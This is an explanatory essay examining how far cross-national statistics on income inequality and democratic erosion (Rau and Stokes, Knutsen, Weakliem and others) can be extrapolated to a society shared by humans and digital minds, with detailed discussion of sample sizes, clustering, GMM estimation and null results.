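# How far research on inequality and democracy applies to inequality between humans and digital minds

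## What is being extrapolated, and to what?

For decades, political scientists have compared countries to find out whether economic inequality endangers democracy. More recently, philosophers have begun to ask how humans might share a society with digital minds, meaning computer systems with minds that could matter morally or politically for their own sake. Together, these subjects raise the question of whether a society of humans and digital minds could stay democratic if one side held vastly more wealth than the other. Nobody can observe such a society, so the nearest evidence is the research on countries. Using that research means extrapolating, or applying a finding to populations or numerical values outside those that produced it.

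### The terms

Philosophers dispute whether any digital mind exists today. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machines with conscious experiences, desires and the capacity to reason and decide for themselves, and they allow that a few very limited ones may already exist. Moral status would give such a machine a claim on others. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) define an entity as having moral status if it or its interests matter to some degree for its own sake. Unlike people, digital minds would be easy to copy. A single AI model can run as many copies at once, each called an instance, and Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. The human-digital gap is the difference in resources between humans and digital minds, whichever group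 has more.

In most of the research on countries, democracy means a procedure. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the economic origins of dictatorship and democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) call a country democratic if it has certain institutions, such as free and fair elections and free entry into politics. Their definition does not require good or fair policies. It also does not require perfect political equality, since people with money can still lobby, bribe and persuade. A shared democracy would then be a society in which humans and digital minds live under one government that voters can remove in free elections. Whether the digital minds would vote is an open question, and it matters a great deal because the answer determines who the majority is.

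Democratic erosion, or backsliding, occurs when an elected government gradually weakens the courts, press, legislature or elections. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) count a democracy as eroding only when the checks that courts and legislatures impose on the government decline together with those that voters and civil society impose. Erosion is different from a military coup or a dictatorship's failure to become democratic. Much of the theory about inequality was developed to explain coups and transitions, while the newest statistics concern erosion.

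The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which compresses a whole distribution into a number from 0, where all have the same, to 100, where one person has everything. To compute it, a statistician ranks people from poorest to richest, adds up their incomes along the ranking, and measures how far the running total lags behind what it would be under equality. For a society of two groups, with no differences inside either group, the arithmetic is short:

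Gini = the poorer group's percentage of the population − its percentage of the income

If the poorer 90% share half of all income, the Gini is 90 − 50 = 40. A top share is the part of all income or wealth that goes to the richest 1% or 10%, so the top 10% share in this example is 50%. Researchers use both measures because two countries can have the same Gini even if one has a tiny, enormously rich elite and the other has a broad upper class. Figures for income and wealth can also differ widely. Ansell and Samuels (2018), in *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, cite country averages of about 41 for the income Gini and 74 for the wealth Gini.

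The finding being extrapolated is Rau and Stokes's result that democracies with more unequal incomes are more likely to erode. Using incomes after tax and government transfers, they estimated the chance that a democracy is eroding in any given year. The estimate was 4% for a country as equal as Sweden (Gini 26.4), 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States (Gini 38.4), and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in their data.

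### Four mechanisms among humans

We can extrapolate a correlation of this kind more reliably if we know the mechanism, the steps by which the cause produces its effect. Researchers have proposed four relevant mechanisms. All four are theories about people, and they conflict even on whether inequality hurts or helps democracy.

Most of the formal models start from taxation. Where a few people are very rich, the typical voter earns less than the average income and so gains from a tax whose proceeds everyone shares. As the gap widens, that voter stands to gain more and the rich pay a larger share of the revenue, even if the tax rate stays the same. The rich therefore resist democracy. In *Democracy and redistribution*, Boix (2003) made political regimes depend on the kind of assets people hold, how those assets are distributed and the balance of power between social groups. Knutsen (2015),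 in *Reinvestigating the Reciprocal Relationship between Democracy and Income Inequality*, summarises the model as predicting that elites mostly concede democracy more readily when inequality is low, because they have less to lose from the poor setting the tax rate. Acemoglu and Robinson instead predict that a dictatorship is most likely to democratise at intermediate levels of inequality. In a fairly equal dictatorship, such as Singapore, citizens have little reason to revolt. In a very unequal one, such as South Africa before 1994, the elite would rather repress citizens than pay for redistribution. In between, citizens threaten revolution and do not believe the elite's promises of future redistribution, so only getting the vote will satisfy them. Once a democracy exists, Acemoglu and Robinson predict that greater inequality places a heavier burden on the elite and so gives it a stronger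 motive for a coup.

The rich can also keep elections in place and buy influence over their outcomes. Ansell and Samuels set out this argument fully before disputing it. Money pays for campaigns and bribes, helps decide which issues reach the political agenda, and can fund persuasion that makes an unequal order look fair. In the United States, the financial sector alone spent about $2 billion on lobbying and campaign finance in the 2015–16 federal election cycle. Most such spending influences policy within the rules. It erodes democracy when the wealthy use it to undermine the rules themselves, for instance by getting election oversight defunded, parties obstructed or judges politicised. Some elite influence may even stabilise a democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson point to Colombia, where the two traditional parties kept left-wing rivals out for most of the twentieth century. Highly redistributive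 programmes never emerged there, and the elite had little reason to overthrow the system. Acemoglu and Robinson add that this works only up to a point, since a democracy that does nothing for the majority no longer resolves the conflict that gave rise to it.

Rau and Stokes favour an account in which resentful voters and an ambitious elected leader do the damage, and the rich hardly need to act. People who feel left behind lose confidence in legislatures, courts and even elections, so a leader who attacks those institutions can say that they were already corrupt and little is being lost. Such leaders come from the left, like Evo Morales in Bolivia, and from the right, like Viktor Orbán in Hungary. Inequality also increases polarization between parties, and citizens who despise the other party will tolerate a good deal from their own. When Rau and Stokes held polarization constant, inequality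 still predicted democratic erosion. They take this as a sign that polarization is one of several ways inequality leads to erosion, and they leave the exact mechanisms to further research.

The remaining theory, from Ansell and Samuels's *Inequality and Democratisation*, reverses the argument and holds that the threat to property under a dictatorship comes from the rulers. Their model has a landed elite that governs and can seize part of everyone else's income, a bourgeoisie that lives off industry, and a mass of poor people. As industry grows, the bourgeoisie has more to lose from seizure and a better chance of winning a rebellion, so the elite may do best to grant it political rights. Industrial growth therefore raises both income inequality and the pressure for democracy. They contrast China in 1880, where almost everyone was equally poor and the Gini was only 24, with Britain, which democratised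 and had a Gini of 51 in 1867, the year of the Second Reform Act. They expect inequality in land, however, to hold democracy back, because land cannot be moved out of a tax collector's reach. Their 2018 paper extends the argument to existing democracies, where it says the well-off have little reason to undermine a system that enforces their contracts and that they often helped to design.

### The inference in steps

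The reasoning from countries to digital minds runs as follows:

1. Economic inequality endangers democracy among humans.
2. The human-digital gap would be inequality of the same sort, only larger.
3. Therefore the human-digital gap would endanger a shared democracy at least as much.

Premise 1 is a claim about evidence, and its strength depends on how many cases the finding rests on, whether inequality weakens democracy or the two merely have common causes, and how much the result changes with the way researchers measure each of them. Rau and Stokes report a positive association between inequality and democratic erosion across more than 100 statistical models. Knutsen, whose models allow for democracy affecting inequality as well as the reverse, found no robust effect of income inequality on the level of democracy, the chance of a transition to it, or its survival. Ansell and Samuels also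 found no robust effect in data on more than 100 countries since 1960, whichever measures they used. These studies differ in period and outcome, so they do not flatly contradict one another, but the premise is not an established fact that only needs to be applied to a new setting.

Premise 2 says the gap would be "of the same sort", which presupposes that inequality can be measured in a population whose members can be copied, and that the causes at work among humans would also work between humans and digital minds. The premise should also fit what other large gaps between unlike parties have led to. Even in research on humans, the theory and the statistics describe different kinds of inequality. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is about inequality between groups, an elite and the citizens, while the statistics mostly describe differences among individuals or households. Acemoglu and Robinson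 warn that the theory's predictions may not translate into statements about the Gini, particularly where the political conflict is ethnic or religious. Because the human-digital gap is between groups, the theory may fit it more closely than the statistics do.

The conclusion also depends on the other half of the premise, "only larger". More inequality means at least as much danger only if the danger does not start to fall somewhere beyond the range observed in countries. The theories disagree about this. For a democracy that already exists, the tax argument implies that the danger rises with inequality, while the property argument implies that even high inequality need not threaten it. What the statistical models imply beyond the observed range is a separate question.

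The inference could also fail and its conclusion still be true. Shulman and Bostrom worry that if digital minds had equal votes and made up an enormous supermajority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to control government transfers and the system of property. This danger comes from the number of digital minds, so it would arise even if inequality had never harmed a human democracy.

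### Three different gaps

The phrase "human-digital gap" covers situations so unlike one another that a single answer for all of them would be worth little.

Digital minds might be far richer than humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider a division in which 99.99% of resources go to digital minds that are exceptionally good at turning resources into well-being, and 0.01% go to humans. They suggest that humans might still find this division more than 90% as desirable as having everything, because digital minds could create so much wealth. Humans would then be very poor relative to digital minds but perhaps very comfortable in absolute terms. They might also be outnumbered, whereas in the tax models the poor outnumber the rich.

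Digital minds might instead own little or nothing, because the law denies them property or competition leaves them without any. Shulman and Bostrom reason that if firms keep making digital workers until a worker's wage only just covers the cost of one more, wages could fall towards the cost of running a machine, which might be too little for a human to live on. Bostrom and Shulman fear that digital minds could become an abused subordinate caste, and that an unusually compliant one could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. In this case inequality would favour humans, or at least those who do not depend on wages.

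In the third situation, a few humans own the digital minds and collect what they earn. The politically important gap is then between those owners and everybody else, and a top share measures it without any adjustment. This case is the closest to the country data. It can easily coincide with digital poverty, since minds that are property would normally own nothing themselves. But the question about digital poverty is how excluding digital minds affects a democracy they share with humans, whereas concentrated ownership could threaten a democracy of humans alone, even if no machine had any moral status.

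Some present-day AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can make purchases through accounts that the user connects. The user pays the bill and owns the goods. Access to the account gives the agent no income or savings, so any inequality that such agents add for now is among humans.

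## How many cases does the finding rest on?

The best recent support for the first premise, that inequality endangers democracy among humans, is a study by Rau and Stokes, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* at the end of December 2024. Its main model uses 1,922 country-years (each is one country observed in one year), but these include only 23 cases in which a democracy began to erode. Having so few cases limits what we can learn from the study about human democracies, and limits even more what we can learn about a society unlike any in the data.

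### How Rau and Stokes counted erosion

The data cover 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. Rau and Stokes included a country only if it stayed democratic throughout or began as a democracy and eroded into autocracy, as Venezuela did. They left out democracies that fell to coups, so their result does not bear on the coups in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

Democratic erosion is hard to identify because leaders tend to proceed slowly and by stealth. Rau and Stokes followed a method that the political scientist Melis Laebens developed from the ratings of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that surveys experts about each country's institutions. Five of the ratings concern courts and legislatures, such as whether the government complies with the high court and whether the legislature investigates the government. Another seven concern voters and civil society, such as harassment of journalists,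 censorship and the independence of election officials. For a country to count as eroding, at least one rating in each group must have fallen over the past five years by an amount that is credible at the 68% level. This threshold is lenient, since researchers more often use 95%. The country must also have had at least one peaceful change of power, and it must not have been an autocracy when the leader first won office.

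The count also depends on judgement. Laebens examined each candidate and removed those where the ratings fell for reasons other than a leader's power grab, mostly political instability after corruption scandals. Rau and Stokes then dropped three cases that Laebens had described as erosion (Argentina under Menem, Colombia under Uribe and the Dominican Republic under Mejía) because the V-Dem ratings did not show the required declines.

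That left 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries (the Philippines had two), lasting nine years on average. Rau and Stokes name all the countries in *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, a later article for the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). Seven are in Latin America and the Caribbean, six in post-communist Europe, five in sub-Saharan Africa and none in western Europe. The other four are India, the Philippines, Turkey and the United States.

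### The estimates

Rau and Stokes used a logit model, a standard tool for outcomes that either occur or do not. It works with odds, the probability that a country is eroding divided by the probability that it is not. In the simplest version, the only predictor is the Gini coefficient of incomes after taxes and transfers:

logarithm of the odds of erosion = −4.934 + 0.067 × Gini

Each additional Gini point multiplies the odds by about 1.07, so ten points nearly double them. The estimate of 0.067 has a standard error of 0.017, which is the typical distance by which such an estimate misses the truth by chance. The association is clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so ten Gini points could multiply the odds by as little as 1.4 or as much as 2.7.

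This equation produced the yearly risks of erosion, which range from 4% for Sweden to 31% for South Africa. Every year of a spell of erosion counts equally toward these risks, so the chance that erosion starts in a given year is much lower.

Adding national income per person to the model left the inequality estimate almost unchanged, at 0.066. With the calendar year added as well, the estimate was 0.071 and the standard error had grown by half, to 0.026. Rau and Stokes included the year because they suspected that leaders copy one another, and they found that erosion was more common in later years. This is only limited evidence of copying, because spells of erosion last nine years on average, so the number of eroding countries could rise through the period even if new spells began at a steady rate.

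Inequality also remained associated with erosion in a fuller model that controlled for polarization, region, the age of the democracy and the quality of the bureaucracy. Rau and Stokes found no sign that age protects a democracy from erosion, even when they left out the United States. This surprised them because older democracies had been much safer from coups.

Given two random country-years, one in which democracy was eroding and one in which it was not, the model with inequality, income and the year assigned the higher risk to the eroding one about 80% of the time. A model with polarization and the year did so 83% of the time, and adding inequality raised that to 88%. These are good scores for so few variables, but because the pairs consist of country-years, ranking one long-eroding country correctly counts for every year of its erosion.

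Rau and Stokes also left out each case of erosion in turn, and inequality remained statistically significant every time, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce so strong an association. They then recoded India, the Philippines and Senegal as never having eroded, because the political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman do not count them as cases of erosion. This removed four of the 23 spells, but the finding still held. The result therefore does not depend on any single country or on the most disputed codings. Leaving out one case at a time would not reveal dependence on a whole group, such as the seven countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, but a model that allows each region its own baseline risk gave similar results, which largely addresses that concern.

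### Why 1,922 rows are not 1,922 pieces of evidence

Inequality usually changes little from one year to the next, and a democracy that is eroding this year will probably still be eroding next year. Hungary in 2015 and Hungary in 2016 are therefore almost the same observation. Splitting the dataset into months would give it 23,064 rows, and a formula that treated every row as independent would shrink the standard error by a factor of about 3.5 without any new information about democracy. Counting country-years instead of countries overstates the evidence in the same way, though less severely.

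About 9% of the rows, or roughly 170, are years of erosion, and they all belong to the 23 spells. The 70 countries where democracy never eroded are also evidence, since a good model must give low risks to countries like Sweden. But when events are this rare, precision depends mostly on the number of events, so another year of data from a stable democracy adds little.

Rau and Stokes dealt with the repetition by clustering their standard errors by country. If the model underestimates the risk in Hungary, it will probably do so in every year of Orbán's rule, so what looks like ten errors is closer to one error repeated ten times. The ordinary formula assumes that the ten are independent and therefore partly cancel out. The clustered formula first adds up the errors within each country, weighted by the values of the predictors, and then calculates the uncertainty from those country totals. The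 0.017 comes from this more cautious calculation. Rau and Stokes's graph of risk rising with inequality shows ranges from the ordinary formula, so the clustered figure is the better guide to the result's uncertainty.

Clustering can be unreliable when an estimate depends on very few countries. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) that if only a few clusters receive some treatment, the method can make chance results look significant too often, though the problem often fades quickly as more clusters receive it. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) adds that the number of treated units matters, whatever their share of the sample. With one treated unit, the clustered standard error is far too small even if there are a hundred untreated units. Rau and Stokes's main estimate avoids this problem because inequality varies across all 92 countries, but an estimate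 for some unusual kind of society with only two or three examples in the data would not.

The formula also assumes that events in different countries are independent. Rau and Stokes give reasons to doubt this. After Hugo Chávez had the Venezuelan constitution rewritten in 1999, Rafael Correa in Ecuador and Evo Morales in Bolivia did the same. If those leaders were following an example, the three cases provide less evidence than three independent ones would, and the effective number of events is below 23.

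In another test, Rau and Stokes kept only the years with national elections, when voters could bring in or remove a would-be autocrat. This removed many near-duplicate rows and barely changed the result, but the 68 elections held during erosion still come from the same 23 spells. The eroding years in all of the more than 100 models that Rau and Stokes report also come from those spells. The models show that the finding does not depend on one choice of method, but they are not separate confirmations of it.

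The test with country fixed effects uses even fewer countries. It compares each country only with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries. Inequality remained a significant predictor. But this kind of logit model drops every country where democracy never eroded, because the outcome there never changes. Cook, Hays and Franzese (2018), in *Fixed effects in rare events data*, show that dropping these countries does not itself bias the estimated coefficient. It does tend to inflate the predicted risks, because the remaining countries are the riskier ones. The test therefore supports the direction of Rau and Stokes's finding using at most 22 countries, but it is a poor guide to the size of the risk. In the Democracy Paradox podcast interview *Susan Stokes on Democratic Backsliders* (2025), Stokes expressed confidence that the level of inequality predicts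 erosion but called the impact of changing levels hard to study. Democracy eroded in several post-communist countries after inequality had risen, and Stokes said that whether the rise was responsible could not be determined from the available data.

### Counting only the onsets

A reanalysis from December 2025 avoids most of the repetition by asking only what predicts that erosion will start in a given year in a democracy that is not yet eroding. It appeared on David Weakliem's blog, *Just the social facts, ma'am*. Weakliem was a professor of sociology at the University of Connecticut until 2021, edits the journal *Comparative Sociology* and has written a book on hypothesis testing. In *Economics and/or politics?*, Weakliem (2025) counted each country's years up to and including the one in which erosion began, and left out the remaining years of erosion. The United States, for instance, contributes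 the 22 years from 1995 to 2016, with erosion beginning in 2016.

Weakliem wanted to know whether the form of government might account for the inequality finding. There are good reasons to think presidential systems riskier. An outsider can win the presidency without recruiting candidates for parliament, presidents and legislatures can come into conflict, and a bad president is harder to remove than a bad prime minister. Semi-presidential systems, like that of France, have both an elected president and a prime minister who answers to parliament. The onsets divide very unevenly:

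| Form of government | Years at risk | Onsets | Yearly risk of onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | 1,115 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Semi-presidential | 516 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Presidential | 488 | 14 | 2.9% |
| Other (such as Switzerland) | 78 | 0 | 0% |

Presidential democracies began to erode at about eight times the rate of parliamentary ones. Weakliem expected that controlling for the form of government would reduce or eliminate the inequality estimate, but it did not. The coefficient for inequality alone was 0.078, with a standard error of 0.024, and it was still 0.078 after adding a single distinction between parliamentary systems and the two other main types. Two other ways of coding the form of government gave 0.063 and 0.081.

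These figures are close to Rau and Stokes's 0.067, which suggests that their result does not come from counting the same long spells repeatedly. In Weakliem's simplest model, the chance that erosion starts in a given year is about 0.4% for a country as equal as Sweden and 1.1% for one as unequal as the United States. Over 26 years, those rates amount to roughly a 10% and a 24% chance. Weakliem found no clear sign that inequality or the form of government affects a country's chance of leaving erosion once it has begun.

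The association holds under different codings of erosion, with any one case removed, with onsets analysed instead of years, and with a control that could plausibly have explained it away. That is sturdy for a finding about 23 events. *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, a sceptical essay on the wider literature, also treats the association as fairly robust, but objects that it is only a correlation.

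### What 23 onsets cannot separate

The data are too limited to answer many further questions, as the results for form of government show. Weakliem estimates that a system other than a parliamentary one multiplies the odds of an onset by about 3.5, but the 95% range runs from 1.2 to more than 10. There was also no statistical basis for choosing among the three ways of coding the form of government. Weakliem reasonably relied on theory instead, preferring to group presidential and semi-presidential systems together because the arguments about risk seemed to apply about equally to both.

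The same shortage of events affects how we should interpret the factors that did *not* predict erosion. In *Research needed on tipping points and reversal of erosions in democracy*, a letter to the journal, K. Fiscella called it "striking" that only three variables predicted erosion, which in Rau and Stokes's fuller model are inequality, polarization and the calendar year. Fiscella also raised the choice of period and the small number of variables in the models. In *Reply to Fiscella*, Rau and Stokes (2025) answered that they wanted to explain the recent rise in erosion, that earlier threats to democracy were mostly coups, and that several key variables have much better data in recent years. They had also tried a measure of corruption in unpublished work and found no robust association.

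Rau and Stokes are right not to extend their period back to the 1960s, because that would mostly add coups, which are a different phenomenon. But this rules out the obvious way to get more cases. They report a correlation of 0.73 between their measures of corruption and state capacity, where 1 would mean that one measure exactly predicts the other. To separate the effects of two traits that so often occur together, a researcher needs many countries that have one without the other, and 22 eroding countries cannot include many. So the absence of a robust result for corruption is weak evidence that it makes no difference. Even the effect of poverty is unresolved. In the model that includes the calendar year, halving a country's income per person might roughly double the odds of erosion or leave them unchanged.

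In their reply, Rau and Stokes describe inequality as one structural factor among more complex processes. In their account of party history, left-wing parties courted educated city dwellers while right-wing parties kept opposing social spending, which gave nationalist parties a chance to win over voters who felt left behind. They add that highly unequal countries in the Global South took a different path to democratic erosion. If so, the single coefficient of 0.067 averages over at least two processes, and inequality could matter more in one than in the other.

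Finding out whether the effect of inequality differs between groups of countries, such as those led by presidents and those led by prime ministers, would take far more data than finding the average effect. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates how much more data is needed in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). In an experiment with two groups of equal size, the difference between the groups' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect. Gelman also assumes that the difference is half as large as the average, as when a treatment has an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in the other. The ratio of the difference to its standard error is then a quarter of the ratio for the average effect. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, making the two ratios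 equal takes 4² = 16 times as much data.

The figure of 16 depends on how much the effect differs between the groups. If the effects were 30 and 10, four times the data would be enough, and if they were 40 and 0, the original sample would suffice. But a moderate difference would require 16 times the 23 onsets, or 368, which would take about four centuries to accumulate at the pace of 1995 to 2020. The real data are also less favourable than Gelman's example, because the onsets are split 14 to 4 between presidential and parliamentary systems.

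Searching the existing data for such differences anyway could mislead. Gelman considers a study whose average effect is 2.8 times its standard error. Rau and Stokes's estimate is similar, at 2.7 times its standard error with income and the year held constant. Such a study has an 80% chance of detecting the average effect but only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction (a difference in the effect between groups) half as large. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

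To apply the finding to digital minds, we would need to know how the effect of inequality changes from one type of society to another. The 23 onsets are too few to show even whether inequality is more dangerous under a president than under a prime minister. A society that humans shared with digital minds would differ from all 92 countries far more than those countries' constitutions differ from one another, so any evidence that inequality would be equally dangerous there must come from outside this dataset.

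## Does inequality weaken democracy, or do the two have common causes?

Rau and Stokes found a correlation between inequality and democratic erosion. Inequality may weaken democracy, a weak democracy may let inequality grow (reverse causation), or something else may drive both (confounding). Researchers call the last two problems endogeneity. Rau and Stokes consider reverse causation unlikely in their data. But a large gap between humans and digital minds would by itself endanger democracy only if inequality causes the erosion.

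Oil can confound the relationship between inequality and democracy. Dependence on oil or other natural resources may keep a dictator in power and also concentrate income in a few hands. Researchers who ignored oil would then find unequal countries less democratic, even if inequality had no effect on democracy. Knutsen therefore controls for oil and gas income, but researchers can only control for causes they can identify and measure. *The scientific limits of understanding the (potential) relationship between complex social phenomena* (Krauss, 2015) lists property rights, the spread of education, tax evasion, political unrest and social norms among the possible common causes, and several of these are hard to measure.

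### Equality as a product of democracy

The history of Mauritius illustrates reverse causation, in which democracy reduces inequality. In *Inequality and Democracy* (2009), the political scientist Christian Houle observed that most poor countries with stable democracies are very equal, including Mauritius, India, Costa Rica and Jamaica. But Knutsen points out that Mauritius was quite unequal at decolonization. The economy depended on sugar, and plantation owners of European origin, who made up 1–2% of the population, received much of the national income. Between 1965 and 1987 the Gini index fell from 50 to 37. Democratic governments expanded schooling and health care, introduced progressive taxes, and used sugar tax revenue to build up a textile industry in which most of the workers were poor women.

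By 1987, democracy in Mauritius had already survived the country's most unequal years and had helped to reduce inequality. A researcher who used the Gini from that year would miss this history and count Mauritius as an equal country that stayed democratic. Greater equality may in turn have made the democracy safer. We also cannot tell from this case how far the Gini would have fallen under a different kind of government.

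Democracy does not always reduce inequality. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) reports some evidence that inequality tends to rise after democratization where land is very unequally distributed or the economy has already moved far beyond farming. Krauss cites two of the paper's examples, the former Soviet countries after 1989 and South Africa after 1990. One proposed explanation is that democracy lets members of excluded groups take part in the economy, and some of them do much better than others.

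A simple comparison of countries overstates the harm inequality does to democracy if democracy reduces inequality, as in Mauritius, and understates it if democracy increases inequality. Without knowing which pattern is more common, we cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### Houle on why democracies survive

Houle's article distinguished the chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy from the chance that an existing democracy survives. It found that inequality had no clear effect on democratization but made democracies more likely to collapse. The tax argument is consistent with this pattern. Under a dictatorship, inequality strengthens both the demand for democracy and the resistance to it, but once a democracy exists, it mainly strengthens the motive for a coup. Democratic survival is the more relevant outcome for digital minds, at least where they would join an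 existing democracy.

Houle measured inequality by how income is divided between wages and capital, reasoning that most people live off wages while the very rich live largely off what they own. Knutsen used the same kind of model, the same measures and a separate baseline for each calendar year, and also found that democracies with lower inequality were more stable. Without the yearly baselines, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. When Knutsen measured inequality with Gini coefficients instead, it was never close to significant.

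Knutsen fairly concludes that Houle's finding is not robust, but the finding could still be right. Yearly baselines are worth including because democracies tend to fail in worldwide waves, and without them the effects of a bad decade may be mistaken for the effect of inequality. But including them removed about half of Knutsen's sample. Neither Houle's models nor Knutsen's re-estimates account for reverse causation. Knutsen tried versions that would, but the calculations did not converge. So the survival of a democracy, the outcome that matters most here, has not had the stricter test that Knutsen applied to the overall level of democracy.

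### Knutsen's attempt to remove the feedback

That test uses about 3,000 country-years from 120 countries, from the early 1960s to 2008. Its main measure of equality is the share of manufacturing income that goes to wages, and its main measure of democracy is the Polity index, which rates how openly and competitively a country chooses its leaders and how far other institutions can check them. Knutsen rescaled the index to run from 0 to 100.

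The ideal way to remove endogeneity would be to find an instrument, something that changes inequality but has no other connection to democracy, so that any political change that follows it must come through inequality. Knutsen found two usable instruments for democracy, both based on the international climate when a country's regime began, but none for inequality. National savings rates seemed a candidate, because rich owners of capital may save more of their income, but they predicted inequality too weakly.

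Knutsen turned instead to a method called system GMM (GMM stands for generalized method of moments), which builds instruments out of each country's own past. It starts from an equation of this form:

democracy this year = a × democracy last year + b × wage share last year + controls + lasting country traits + this year's shock

The number of interest is b. The method then works as follows:

1. Subtract the previous year's equation from this year's. A country's lasting traits, such as its colonial history, are the same in both years and drop out. What remains relates changes in democracy to changes in the wage share.
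2. Replace the actual change in the wage share with the change that its level some years earlier would predict. A political upheaval in 1990 can affect wages in 1991, but it cannot have affected wages in 1987. Using the older figure therefore removes the feedback from democracy to wages.
3. Add the original equation back in, this time using past changes in the wage share to predict its current level. This helps because inequality moves slowly, and an old level says little about the next small change.

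An estimate that uses only steps 1 and 2 is called difference GMM. Step 3 makes it system GMM.

Both versions assume that shocks do not carry over from year to year in ways the model misses, which would contaminate the older wage figures too. They also assume that the old wage share affects today's democracy only through the variables in the equation. System GMM further assumes that past changes in the wage share are unrelated to a country's lasting traits. A country with a strong labour movement might violate this if the movement steadily raises wages and also defends elections. Statistical tests can detect some violations, but they lose power when a model has too many instruments for its number of countries. Knutsen's main system GMM model has 134 instruments for 120 countries, slightly more than is ideal.

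The table gives the estimated change in the democracy score when the wage share is 10 points higher. For comparison, Sweden's wage share in 2000 was 14 points above that of the United States. A positive number means equality helps democracy. The ranges follow from the standard errors that Knutsen's results imply.

| Method | Change in democracy score (0–100) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Controls only | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.4 |
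| Country and year fixed effects | 2.4 | 0.5 to 4.3 |
| Difference GMM, first year | 1.4 | −1.4 to 4.1 |
| System GMM, first year | −0.6 | −1.7 to 0.4 |

Fixed effects did not weaken the association between equality and democracy, so lasting differences between countries do not fully explain it. The association became statistically insignificant only when Knutsen also allowed for feedback. It mostly remained insignificant with other measures of democracy and inequality, and with data averaged over five-year periods.

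Overall, Knutsen found no robust evidence that income inequality affects democracy, though there were exceptions. Countries that report wage data are more democratic than those that do not, with average democracy scores of 63 and 42, so Knutsen also ran the models after filling the gaps with statistical predictions. Equality then had a significant positive effect on democracy in three of twelve models, but only one of the three was properly specified.

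The evidence that democracy reduces inequality is also mixed. Using the two instruments for democracy, Knutsen estimated that moving from the bottom of the democracy scale to the top raises the wage share by about 6 points. When inequality was measured by Gini coefficients instead, most models showed no such effect. Mauritius therefore shows what can happen, but we cannot assume that democracy has generally made countries more equal.

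### What a null result can rule out

The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that the effect is zero. The range for difference GMM includes both zero and the 2.4 points that Knutsen found with fixed effects. The range for system GMM is narrower, but it covers only the first year. In that model a country keeps about 96% of its democracy score from one year to the next, so small yearly effects accumulate. An effect at the upper end of the range, 0.4 points in the first year, would grow to about 12 points in the long run.

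The models with Gini coefficients are even less precise. In one that uses income before taxes and five-year periods, the estimated effect of a ten-point increase in the Gini coefficient is a change of −1.9 points in the democracy score in the next period, with a range from −7 to +3. If a loss of 7 points kept accumulating, it would eventually reach about 22 points, more than a third of the roughly 60 points that the Philippines gained when it democratized after Ferdinand Marcos fell.

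Inequality could more than double the risk of erosion without having a detectable effect in a model of average democracy scores. In Weakliem's reanalysis, the yearly chance that erosion begins was about 0.4% at Sweden's level of inequality and 1.1% at that of the United States. If erosion lowers a democracy's score by 30 points, the extra inequality would lower the average score by about one point over five years (0.7% × 5 × 30). In Knutsen's Gini model, the standard error for the same difference in inequality is about three points, so a one-point effect would be hard to distinguish from zero.

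So Knutsen's null result and Rau and Stokes's correlation are compatible. Knutsen's data also end in 2008 and include dictatorships. His result makes it harder to argue that inequality has a large and general effect on political regimes, but it is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect on a rare event.

The same caution applies to two other null results. Ansell and Samuels give examples that don't fit well with the claim that inequality weakens democracy. Inequality fell in Brazil in the 2000s, but its democracy did not improve, while Turkey's democracy declined with no apparent change in inequality. The United States was more equal in the middle of the twentieth century, when many Black citizens could not vote. Ansell and Samuels also have the broadest set of measures, combining income, land and wealth inequality with three indices of democracy, so their null result is unlikely to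 come from one unlucky choice of index. But using many measures does not remove a common cause, and a confounder can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. If countries with strong courts tolerate more inequality, for instance, the courts could offset the damage to democracy and make inequality look harmless.

Their property argument also implies a common cause. If economic elites help design a democracy's institutions, they influence both how wealth is distributed and how the political system works.

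Caeiro, Gisselquist and Puzon (2025), in *Inequality, income, and democracy in perspective*, tested Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that democracy is most likely at intermediate levels of inequality. They report "no discernible net effect of inequality on democracy", and add that this result holds across different methods, outcomes and groups of countries. Opposite effects might still be cancelling out, however, if inequality encourages demands for democracy in some places and attacks on it in others. The sceptical essay *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, which quotes this finding, also reports mixed results from its own analysis. Countries where the richest 1% receive a larger share of income are less democratic, but when the essay's author followed countries over time, the few significant effects were tiny.

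### Wealth in the fifty states

Most of these studies concern income. *Rising Wealth Inequality and Democratic Backsliding across U.S. States* (Schechtl 2025) examines wealth instead, and compares the fifty American states rather than countries. It uses the State Democracy Index, which the political scientist Jacob Grumbach built from measures of how states run elections, who can vote and how fairly states draw electoral districts. Scores fell in states where wealth became more concentrated. The association was strongest for the wealth shares of the top 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

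In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality in New York, Schechtl explained the advantage of comparing US states. Their laws differ, but they share a constitution and a federal system, so they have far more in common with each other than the United States has with a country in East Asia. Wealth may also matter more than income for political power, because its owners can keep it, spend it on politics at any time, or pass it on to their children.

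Schechtl's main test uses fixed effects for states and years. The year effects remove anything that happens to all states at once, such as a national recession. The state effects mean that the test compares each state only with itself, so New York does not contradict the finding, even though it has some of the most unequal wealth in the country and a fairly good democracy score.

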